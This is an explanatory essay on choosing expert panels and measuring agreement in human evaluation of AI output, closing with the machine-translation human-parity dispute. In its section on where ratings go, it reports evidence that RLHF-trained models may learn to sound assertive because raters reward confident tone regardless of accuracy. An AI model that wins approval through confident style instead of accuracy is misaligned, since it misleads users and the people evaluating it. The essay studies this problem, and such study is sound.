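# Choosing experts and domains for human evaluation of AI output

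## What an annotation study measures and how it can go wrong

In an annotation study, people rate, label or compare items under shared instructions. In AI research, the items are mostly AI outputs, such as a translated paragraph or a reply to a medical question. Researchers ask people because many qualities they care about, such as whether advice is safe or an explanation is clear, cannot be computed with a formula. They use the ratings to compare and train AI systems, and to check LLM judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of human raters.

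A study's panel is the group of people who rate the outputs. Some panels consist of experts, chosen for their training, experience or tested skill in the subject. Others consist of crowdworkers, hired through an online task marketplace without needing any subject knowledge. Two panels can reach different verdicts on the same outputs, and one panel's verdict can change when the questions come from another subject.

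### One claim, three samples

Suppose a company has two chatbots, A and B, and wants to know which gives better answers. It writes two questions on tenancy law and two on cooking, then asks both chatbots all four. Three raters read each pair of answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote which, and pick the better one. Rater 3 happens to have worked as a housing adviser.

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 (housing adviser) |
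|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy 1 | B | B | A |
| Tenancy 2 | B | A | A |
| Cooking 1 | B | B | B |
| Cooking 2 | A | B | B |

B wins 8 of the 12 comparisons, and the company announces that B is the better chatbot. In doing so, it treats the three people and four questions as samples of a wider range of raters, domains (the subject areas or occupations from which a study draws its items) and items within each domain, and any of these samples can be bad.

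The two raters without a legal background preferred B's tenancy answers in three of four comparisons, while the housing adviser preferred A's in both. Perhaps B got a notice period wrong and only the adviser noticed. If so, three housing advisers would presumably have preferred A in all six tenancy comparisons, and B's total would have been 5 instead of 8.

The mix of domains also affects the result. B won five of six comparisons on cooking but only three of six on tenancy, so its overall two-thirds depends on the company having split the comparisons equally between the two. Research on summarization has had a similar problem. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, points out that journalists put the important facts first. A program that copies the first three sentences of a news article therefore does very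 well, and a system that has learned the same shortcut may do much worse on other kinds of text.

As for the items, if the company replaced the first cooking question with one on which all three raters preferred A, B would again drop to 5 of 12. Each answer is also only one sample of what the chatbot might say, since it can answer the same question differently the next time.

Published studies are bigger than this, but often still small. Gehrmann and colleagues report a median of 100 generated texts per human evaluation, and 39% of the papers in one review used between one and five raters. Gehrmann and colleagues also cite a calculation that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation takes 10,000 perfect judgments. Studies are small partly because annotation is expensive. In one careful protocol for checking accuracy, a 300-word text took an annotator 20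 to 30 minutes and cost about $30, so 100 texts would cost roughly $3,000.

Enlarging one sample does not improve the other two. With a thousand tenancy questions, the company would know very precisely what its three raters think of tenancy answers, but it would still have only one adviser.

### What "better" means

The company also never told its raters what "better" meant. The quality that a rating should capture, such as accuracy, safety or literary merit, is called the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a description of how a construct becomes a number from political science. Researchers start with a loose background concept, narrow it to a precise definition, turn the definition into a scoring procedure, and apply the procedure to get scores.

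Many studies don't define the criterion they measure. Gehrmann and colleagues summarize a review of 165 papers in which 279 of 478 questions about quality left the criterion undefined, and 98 did not name it. The papers used the word "fluency" for 15 different criteria. If two such studies disagree about which system is more fluent, they may have measured different things.

Which panel is right depends on the construct, and it helps to separate constructs by what would settle a dispute between raters.

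Raters can check some answers against a source. For example, they can look up the law to see whether a reply states the correct notice period. For such answers, the panel needs people who can find and understand the source, and who have the time and motivation to do so. A lay rater (one without special training in the subject) may do this well if the source is clear.

For some constructs, the standards of a profession determine what counts as a correct rating. Physicians, for example, share an understanding, from training and practice, of what an adequate summary of a hospital stay must contain, even though no reference book lists one correct summary. A lay rater can also score the summary, but that score will probably reflect its readability. Such constructs need raters from the profession, and deciding who qualifies is a separate problem.

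Sometimes nothing can settle which rating is right, because the construct is a matter of taste. To find out whether readers enjoy a story, the right panel is a sample of those readers, and a professional critic may be a poor substitute. The same is true of user satisfaction. A lawyer can judge whether the tenancy answer is sound, but only a tenant can report whether it helped. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that it is usually more valuable to ask how well a text serves its purpose, though most studies ask raters to judge the text by itself. They add that disagreement between raters need not be error. Even in summarization, when annotators picked the most important sentences of a document, a majority agreed on only 0.6 sentences per document on average.

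One output usually involves several constructs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks, splits "success" into whether the system handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. An agent that grants a refund against company rules has handled the task but violated the policy. If raters give only one overall score, each decides privately how to weigh these criteria.

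### Agreement without accuracy

Reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters or occasions. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion researchers draw from the ratings. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1°C on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4°C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If its scale sat two degrees too high, its readings would still agree with each other, but they would all be wrong.

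Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity by the type of error that affects each. Random error lowers reliability because it makes results inconsistent when someone repeats the procedure, while systematic error damages validity because it pushes results in the same direction every time.

Raters can share a systematic error, just as readings from a badly made thermometer do. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives a good example. Crowdworkers marked whether language models' outputs contained particular kinds of error, including factual errors and unjustified refusals to answer. Agreement was good, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers were also paying attention. When the researchers slipped in a response to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated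 it below the response next to it more than 97% of the time.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, and carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive responses. In the cautious responses, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary responses, while the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers' ratings of factual accuracy therefore partly reflected tone. The researchers, who supplied the "expert" ratings, knew what they were testing and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

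Measurement specialists call this kind of contamination construct-irrelevant variance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who use AI tools, lists superficial fluency and verbosity as typical causes. It also warns of construct underrepresentation, where a measure covers only part of the quality it is meant to assess. The company's study would have this problem if its raters judged only whether the tenancy answers were easy to follow.

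Studies usually measure agreement between raters because there is no answer key. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity. If raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. But they caution that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two observers may share a prejudice. Low agreement can come from a subjective task, poor guidelines or unsuitable raters, according to Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, and the agreement score alone is not enough to tell these causes apart. They recommend repeating the study, with similar or different raters, to see whether the results hold.

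### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two people sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information.

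| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same overall label frequencies but assigned labels at random. Rater A uses "statement" 30% of the time and rater B 40%, so they would both use it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. They would both use "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means the observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

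Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare. If each rater labels 95% of items "statement", they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Harmful outputs are often rare in safety ratings. Fewer than 1% of the outputs in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment were harmful, so two raters who labeled every output harmless without reading any would have agreed on all of them.

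Kappa can be low when a category is rare, even if raters seldom disagree. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, describes a comparison of human and automated checks on laboratory samples with 94.2% agreement but a kappa of only 0.555, and sensibly suggests reporting both figures. McHugh also interprets percentage agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct. That does not follow, because two raters can agree on a wrong answer, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers presumably often did.

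Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that random rating would produce. According to Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) in *K-Alpha Calculator*, it is widely useful because it works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, and values from 0.67 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. These cut-offs make more sense when the ratings have a right answer than when they are matters of taste. A negative alpha points to systematic disagreement, for instance when some raters have reversed the scale.

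For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) defines as the variance of interest divided by the total variance in ratings. The variance of interest usually comes from real differences between the items. If differences in answer quality contribute a variance of 2 and everything else contributes another 2, the ICC is 0.5. There are several versions of the ICC. If one rater gives every answer exactly a point less than a colleague does, the "consistency" version ignores the difference because both raters rank the answers identically, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as disagreement. Consistency is enough for deciding which chatbot is better, provided that every rater scores both, but not for deciding whether a chatbot meets a fixed standard.

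The ICC compares variation between items with the other variation in scores, so it can fall sharply when the items are all about equally good. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports an extreme case, a negative ICC for experts' ratings of the overall quality of research plans that AI systems had written for a lung cancer task. Roughly speaking, the ICC is negative when scores for the same plan differ more than scores for different plans. The average gap between two experts' scores for the same plan was larger than the gap between the systems being compared. The paper lists vague scales, too little rater training, real ambiguity and a lack of variation between plans as possible causes. Whatever the cause, the ratings were weak evidence of which system was better, even though the raters were experts.

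### What more raters can fix

Averaging over several raters makes the result more reliable, because their random errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If R₁ is the reliability of a single rater's scores, the reliability of the average of k raters is

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

With R₁ = 0.4 and five raters, this gives (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77. Ten raters would give 0.87, and reaching 0.90 takes fourteen. The first few added raters help most. The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble those already on the panel and that their errors are independent.

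The average of even very noisy ratings becomes stable with enough raters. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* (2022), 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265, about what the formula predicts.

But 0.99 here means only that another 265 people of the same sort would probably produce nearly the same averages, not that the accurate items got the high scores. Averaging removes random error but not the errors raters share, so a large panel that trusts a confident tone will reliably favor the confident answer. This limits how far a crowd can replace a few experts when rating a construct requires subject knowledge.

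### Where the ratings go next

Flawed ratings can mislead people who read a comparison, and they can also affect how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce the kind of output that raters preferred, so the model can learn the raters' biases too. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its overall quality score. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This is one model, and they call the evidence preliminary, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned raters' preference for assertive answers from its training.

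This problem also affects how researchers validate LLM judges. They usually show that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that those ratings may not be valid. A judge that overrates confident prose, as the crowdworkers do, would score well on such a test. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work showing that the correlation can look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain. A successful check can also become outdated. Gehrmann and colleagues report that automatic metrics trained on ratings of older systems' texts do not always work on the output of newer ones, so researchers need fresh human ratings as the systems improve.

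## Ways of deciding who is an expert

Few research teams know law, cardiology and accounting well enough to judge practitioners in all three, so they have to choose experts without having the expertise themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) examines how a novice can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another. He defines an expert in a domain as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. Someone with a reputation for expertise may lack both. Researchers cannot observe these qualities directly, so they rely on signs: a degree or license, years of practice, nomination by peers, a screening test, or a record of past accuracy.

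### Degrees and licenses

A license is easy to verify when a public register exists. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because experts award them to trainees who have mastered the methods, and accept the propositions, that those experts consider fundamental. A law degree therefore shows that its holder once satisfied other lawyers. A credential is useful evidence when the profession's standards determine the correct rating, as they do for a summary of a hospital stay, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because a whole profession can be wrong. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argues that the real expertise of the mental health professions is very much in doubt despite their emphasis on credentials.

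A degree also doesn't show how closely its holder's expertise matches the question, which affects scores. Research by Stephen Gallo and colleagues, described in The Scientist's *Tough Crowd*, found that the harshest reviews of applications for biomedical research funding often come from the reviewers who know the field best. Another analysis of funding applications found that reviewers with more expertise detected more weaknesses. Two panels of physicians might therefore score the same medical answers differently just because one panel includes more specialists. That difference matters less for ranking two chatbots than for deciding whether an answer is good enough to give to a patient.

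Some studies define expertise by occupation instead of by degree. *RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang et al., 2022) hired English teachers and writers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to compare methods of generating text. Three of them judged each pair of passages, for a total of 600 judgments. People in these occupations presumably read more closely than average. But half of the passages continued Wikipedia articles and half continued literary books, and a good judge of one may be a mediocre judge of the other. Some studies of AI fiction are stricter, requiring a master of fine arts degree in writing.

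### Years of practice

Other studies require a minimum number of years in an occupation, as OpenAI did for GDPval, its benchmark of paid professional tasks. Whether those years produced skill depends on the task. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied its successes. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition develops only if the environment offers valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably linked to what happens next. The person must also have a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

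A fire commander soon finds out whether a building collapses. A stock picker also gets feedback but can learn little from it, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that could help predict how it will change. Feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true. These results gave him reason to be confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

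The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that some studies found experts impressive and others found them poor because competence depends on the task as well as on the person's knowledge, traits and skills. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of the evidence he reviewed, experienced livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, among others, showed real skill. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Most people in the second group have to judge what other people will do, whereas most in the first judge things.

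Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe that it is the rule. Experience also need not bring agreement. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* cites a finding that expert auditors' assessments differed more from each other than those of less experienced auditors did. Researchers who hire "auditors with ten years' experience" therefore have to ask which part of the job the AI output resembles.

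Rating is also a separate task, and raters get little feedback on it. Lawyers sometimes learn that a clause they drafted failed in court, but they seldom learn whether their ratings of a chatbot's contracts were right. Peer review is a similar activity with better records. Editors of a medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, rated every review they received for 14 years, and most reviewers slowly got worse, according to a summary in the European Association of Science Editors' *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011). Science News' *Peer review* reports an average decline of about 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale, with only about 1% of reviewers improving notably. The decline is small, and would take more than twelve years to reach the half point that an editor would notice. Still, there is no sign that practice helped most of these reviewers, though they had plenty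 of it.

### Nomination by peers

People in a profession often know who is good at it. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers who study experts at work usually rely on peer judgment, which can separate highly competent people from mediocre ones with equally long careers. Their example is firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread as far under a different commander. Those firefighters have watched both commanders work, and a nomination is much weaker evidence of skill if the nominator knows only the person's résumé.

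*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether specialists can tell which of their peers will be accurate. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people from fields such as epidemiology, ecology and animal health briefly described their backgrounds. They then rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their subject. Each person answered five to ten of these questions, and the researchers already knew the correct answers. In most workshops, the group then discussed its estimates and everyone answered again.

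The participants agreed closely about status. Peers' ratings of a person correlated at 0.85 with that person's self-rating, and in each workshop they rose with years of experience (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84). This held even where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But status barely predicted accuracy, and the correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

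I would not read these data as showing that reputation is worthless.

 

With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, only a fairly strong correlation can reach significance, and scores based on five to ten questions are noisy, which pulls correlations toward zero. The average correlation between reputation and accuracy, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion, with better-regarded people tending to be more accurate. If this correlation is real, reputation accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in measured accuracy, which is too little to select a panel on.

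Several nominations for the same person may also amount to only one. Goldman shows this with a calculation about agreeing experts, which carries over to nominations. Suppose Xavier nominates a candidate and Yasmin seconds the nomination. Her support is additional evidence only if

P(Yasmin seconds | Xavier nominates, candidate is good) > P(Yasmin seconds | Xavier nominates, candidate is bad)

If Xavier nominates experts and a second person seconds 80% of his nominees whether they are good or bad, her support adds nothing. If she seconds 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, her support doubles the odds that a candidate is good. So a researcher who recruits through one professor's contacts may collect many endorsements that all depend on the professor's opinion. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. A follower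 who is good at choosing whom to follow could be an exception, but a researcher would need some reason to think the nominators are like that.

### Screening tests and past accuracy

A screening test measures performance directly if its questions resemble the work. Burgman and colleagues recommend questions like those the experts will later have to answer, drawn from sources such as unpublished results or past cases. For an annotation study, this means asking candidates to rate AI outputs with known faults. A multiple-choice exam on contract law would test whether candidates know the law, but not whether they notice a missing clause in three pages of fluent text.

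Short tests make many mistakes. Suppose that good candidates judge 85% of outputs correctly, weaker ones judge 70% correctly, and the pass mark is 80%. The binomial distribution gives the following results:

| Test length | Weaker candidates who pass | Good candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 outputs | 38% | 18% |
| 40 outputs | 11% | 14% |

If most applicants are weak, a fair number of them will pass even the longer test. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing more test items into the real work and removing raters who do badly on them.

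A record of past accuracy is like a longer test taken under real conditions. Goldman thinks it may be a novice's best evidence, since a novice can sometimes check a result without being able to produce it. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the prediction was correct. A client can likewise tell that a repaired air conditioner works without knowing how to repair it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that outcomes almost always involve some luck, especially in small samples, so the record has to show repeated good performance. They also describe the correlation between claimed expertise and later performance as modest, which is a reason not to rely on what applicants write about themselves.

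Even a little evidence of accuracy can be more informative than status. For *Predicting experimental results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 314 academics to forecast how hard people would work under 15 incentives in an online experiment. *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the study, gives the average error as 169 for the academics, 171 for PhD students, 187 for undergraduates and 271 for workers on the online marketplace MTurk, compared with about 416 for random guessing. Once the researchers knew something about a person's forecasting accuracy, knowing whether that person was an expert added nothing. Averaging the forecasts of five undergraduates was also about as accurate as averaging those of five academics (errors of 115 and 114). The academics' small advantage over undergraduates therefore came mostly from having less random error, which averaging reduces.

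Many ratings, though, can't be checked against an outcome the way forecasts can. No later event will show whether an explanation was clear. Where answers are available, ignoring them has a drawback. Studies that give every expert equal weight without testing them assume that apparent differences in performance come from chance rather than from lasting properties of the experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this the Random Expert Hypothesis in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*.

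### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, propose a way to test raters without an answer key. They argue that an expert must discriminate, which means responding differently to items that differ, and must be consistent, which means treating similar items alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two in a ratio:

CWS = variance of the rater's scores between items / variance within repeats of the same item

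Suppose three raters each score three outputs twice, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater one | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 37.5 |
| Rater two | 5, 6 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.2 |
| Rater three | 8, 7 | 5, 5 | 2, 3 | 37.5 |

Rater one's averages for the outputs are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the overall average is 5. The squared distances from 5 are 6.25, 0 and 6.25, which add up to 12.5. Multiplying by 2, because there are two scores per output, and dividing by 2, the number of outputs minus one, gives a variance between items of 12.5. The scores for outputs 1 and 3 each lie 0.5 from their pair's average, so their squared distances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. Dividing by 3 (six scores minus three averages) gives a variance within repeats of 0.333. The ratio of the two variances is 12.5 / 0.333 = 37.5. For rater two, the same steps give 0.167 / 0.833 =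 0.2. Rater two's scores vary more within a single output than between outputs, so they carry almost no information about which output is better.

The index is closely related to the intraclass correlation. With two scores per item, (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1) estimates the reliability of a single score from that rater, which is 0.95 for rater one. On a test this short, a rater can still get a high index by luck, and someone who scored at random would get one above about 9.6 one time in twenty. The repeats also have to be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first score.

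Rater three has the same index as rater one but ranks the outputs in the opposite order. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and the index cannot show which, because the formula doesn't take the outputs' real quality into account. A rater who consistently prefers confident prose or rewards length can get a very high index. The index did separate experts from nonexperts in Weiss and Shanteau's two demonstrations, and on tasks with known answers, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting, people with a higher index do tend to be more accurate. But a high index is necessary for expertise, not sufficient, so the index is probably best used to exclude people like rater two.

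### Hiring through expert marketplaces

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies hired many of their experts through specialized marketplaces. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers, journalists and others to companies including OpenAI and Meta. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and describes the work as precarious even for the most qualified workers.

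The best-known figures on the size of this market come from the marketplaces themselves. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives their number as 30,000. That is an average of about $133 per contractor per day, less than one hour's pay at the top rate of $150. Either most contractors work very little or most earn much less than the top rate, so the top rate is a poor guide to what a typical rater earns.

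Neither pay nor headcount is evidence that the contractors are experts. A marketplace's statement that it vets its contractors isn't evidence either, unless it publishes what it checked and how many applicants failed. Different checks catch different kinds of false credentials. Looking up a license number will expose an invented license, but catching an applicant who uses a real lawyer's name takes an identity check. Neither check will expose an exaggerated claim of ten years in banking, but a researcher could contact former employers or have another banker interview the applicant.

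Raters who use AI are harder to detect. A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and submit its verdict, and the study will report a model's preferences as an expert's. The usual quality checks may not catch this. The chatbot could pass a screening test that candidates take at home. It would probably score similar outputs alike, which raises the CWS index, and raters who used the same chatbot would agree with each other. If researchers then validated an LLM judge against these ratings, they might only learn that two models agree. Supervised sessions are a better safeguard, as are short calls in which raters have to explain some of their scores.

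Experts may also have a stake in the result. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A rater might score AI output too high to get more work from the company that made it, or too low out of fear of losing work to AI. Hiding which system wrote each answer reduces both biases, though raters may still recognize a familiar style.

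### Who accepts the work

Even if every credential is real and every rater is honest, the panel contains only people who wanted the job. Bianet describes the workforce as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take on work in their off-hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A law firm partner who earns several times the marketplace rate is unlikely to apply, as is a novelist who objects to AI on principle.

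A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A profession has 2,000 junior and 8,000 senior members, and 30% of the juniors but only 5% of the seniors are willing to rate AI output. The pool of willing raters then consists of 600 juniors and 400 seniors, so juniors are 60% of the pool but 20% of the profession. If juniors prefer chatbot A in 70% of comparisons and seniors in 45%, the profession as a whole is evenly split:

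0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%

A panel drawn at random from the pool would instead favor A:

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%

Hiring more people from the same pool would reduce random error but not the bias. If the pool has too few senior people, researchers who record seniority can give their ratings more weight, but this works only if the seniors who applied judge as other seniors would. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as attitudes to AI.

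Self-selection matters less when raters can check an answer against a source. A recent graduate who looks up a notice period will find the same law as a senior partner. Self-selection matters most when a study claims to report what "lawyers" or "writers" prefer. The people who apply are not necessarily worse judges. A laid-off specialist may be excellent, and may spend more time on the task than a busy colleague would.

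### What a paper should report about its experts

Readers can weigh these problems only if a paper describes its panel. "English teachers and writers", the description in the main text of Krishna and colleagues' paper, gives the occupations but not how anyone confirmed them, and the paper leaves further details to an appendix. Other papers probably have gaps too, since authors who don't define what they measured, a common fault in Gehrmann and colleagues' survey, may well be brief about who measured it. A useful description would include:

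- the criterion for calling someone an expert, how the researchers verified it, and the specialty, country and years of practice of the people who met it
- where the researchers recruited, how many people they approached, and how many declined, failed the screening or dropped out
- the screening test, its pass mark, and raters' results on any hidden test items or repeated items
- pay, time per item, and any ties to the developer of a system under test
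- the rules on using AI tools and how the researchers enforced them
- which experts rated which items, since a cardiologist who rates answers about skin disease is close to a lay rater for that purpose

The last point requires individual ratings, with a code for each rater, because averages don't show who disagreed with whom. On a small panel, specialty, country and years of practice together could identify a person, so researchers may have to publish ranges instead of exact values.

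## Machine translation: professional translators and crowdworkers

Researchers who evaluate machine translation can include a professional's translation among the machine outputs and see whether raters prefer it. If they don't, the machine has supposedly reached "human parity". In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced parity for a system that translated news from Chinese into English. Other researchers soon re-examined the claim, and much of the dispute was about who had done the rating.

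### The dispute over human parity

Under one of Microsoft's definitions, a system reaches parity if its quality scores do not differ significantly from those of human translations. This standard is easier to meet with poor raters, because noisy scores and missed subtle errors make a real difference in quality less likely to be statistically significant.

Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowdworkers who scored isolated sentences from 0 to 100. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) objected in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that Microsoft had said little about the raters' linguistic expertise, that the raters saw the sentences without context, and that half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it should be easier for a machine to translate.

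In a rerun of the comparison, five raters ranked three English versions of each sentence, one by a professional translator, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate. The raters worked through whole articles in order and could see the neighboring sentences. Two were professional translators, and the other three were researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds such systems. The researchers were native speakers of Chinese with advanced English.

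Toral and colleagues count these researchers as non-experts, which affects how to interpret older work. In 2009, Callison-Burch reported that crowdworkers could match the agreement level of "experts", but those experts developed translation systems, so the result doesn't show that crowdworkers can replace professional translators.

The scores below cover the 299 sentences that were originally Chinese. They come from TrueSkill, which turns rankings into a score for each translation. Higher scores are better.

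| | Two professional translators | Three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |
| Human lead over Microsoft | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The human translation's lead was significant in the professionals' ratings but not in the researchers'. A study using only the researchers could have reported parity again. Both groups easily saw that Google Translate was worse, so the choice of raters mattered most for the two translations that were close in quality.

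With only two people in one group and three in the other, though, individual habits could explain part of the difference. One researcher finished only 18 of the 49 articles. One of the professionals was a native speaker of English, while none of the researchers were, so the gap may partly reflect native fluency in English rather than training in translation. Even the professionals' kappa was low. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with earlier work by Castilho and colleagues, who found in 11 languages that crowdworkers accepted machine output more readily than professional translators did.

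The source texts mattered about as much as the raters. On sentences originally written in English, the five raters together put Microsoft's system slightly ahead of the human translation, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports the same five people's rankings, so its table does not independently confirm them. It also reports an experiment in which all the raters were professionals and only the amount of context varied. Four translators compared the human and Microsoft translations for adequacy, meaning how well each conveyed the source. On isolated sentences, they preferred the machine in 49.5% of comparisons and the human in 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. On whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% and the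 machine in 37%, which is a significant difference.

An article about a festival in Hong Kong shows why. The machine translation called the festival the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only one of these sentences can't see that the name has changed. Professional raters were therefore not enough to overturn the parity result on adequacy, because they also needed to see whole articles. On fluency, a separate group of professional revisers, all native speakers of English, preferred the human version whether they saw single sentences or whole articles.

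The dispute extended beyond Microsoft to the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where researchers compare systems on the same texts. An English–Czech system there scored significantly above the human translation, but the organizers warned against treating this as evidence of parity. Several researchers, including Toral in 2020, argued that poor human evaluation had produced false claims of parity, and a much larger study cited their papers in 2021.

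### Marking errors instead of giving a score

That larger study is *Experts, Errors, and Context*, by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021). They collected new ratings for ten translations of the WMT 2020 news texts in each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English. Human translators produced three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machine translation systems produced the rest. The source texts contained 1,418 segments in English and 2,000 in Chinese, where a segment is usually about a sentence.

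Their main method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), asks professional translators to highlight each error, up to five per segment, and label its type and severity. A formula then computes the score:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyze | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste ("neutral") | 0 |

A segment with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced quotation mark gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1 points, and lower scores are better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. Raters must also point to what is wrong, which makes it harder to mark down a translation merely for not being literal.

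Six professionals did this for each language pair, with three of them rating each segment. Some were much harsher than others. For Chinese–English, the harshest rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient gave 3.50, a larger gap than the one between the average machine translation (5.33) and the average human translation (3.53). If different people had rated the human and machine translations, differences in the raters' severity could have determined which scored better. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each rater score all ten systems on the same documents.

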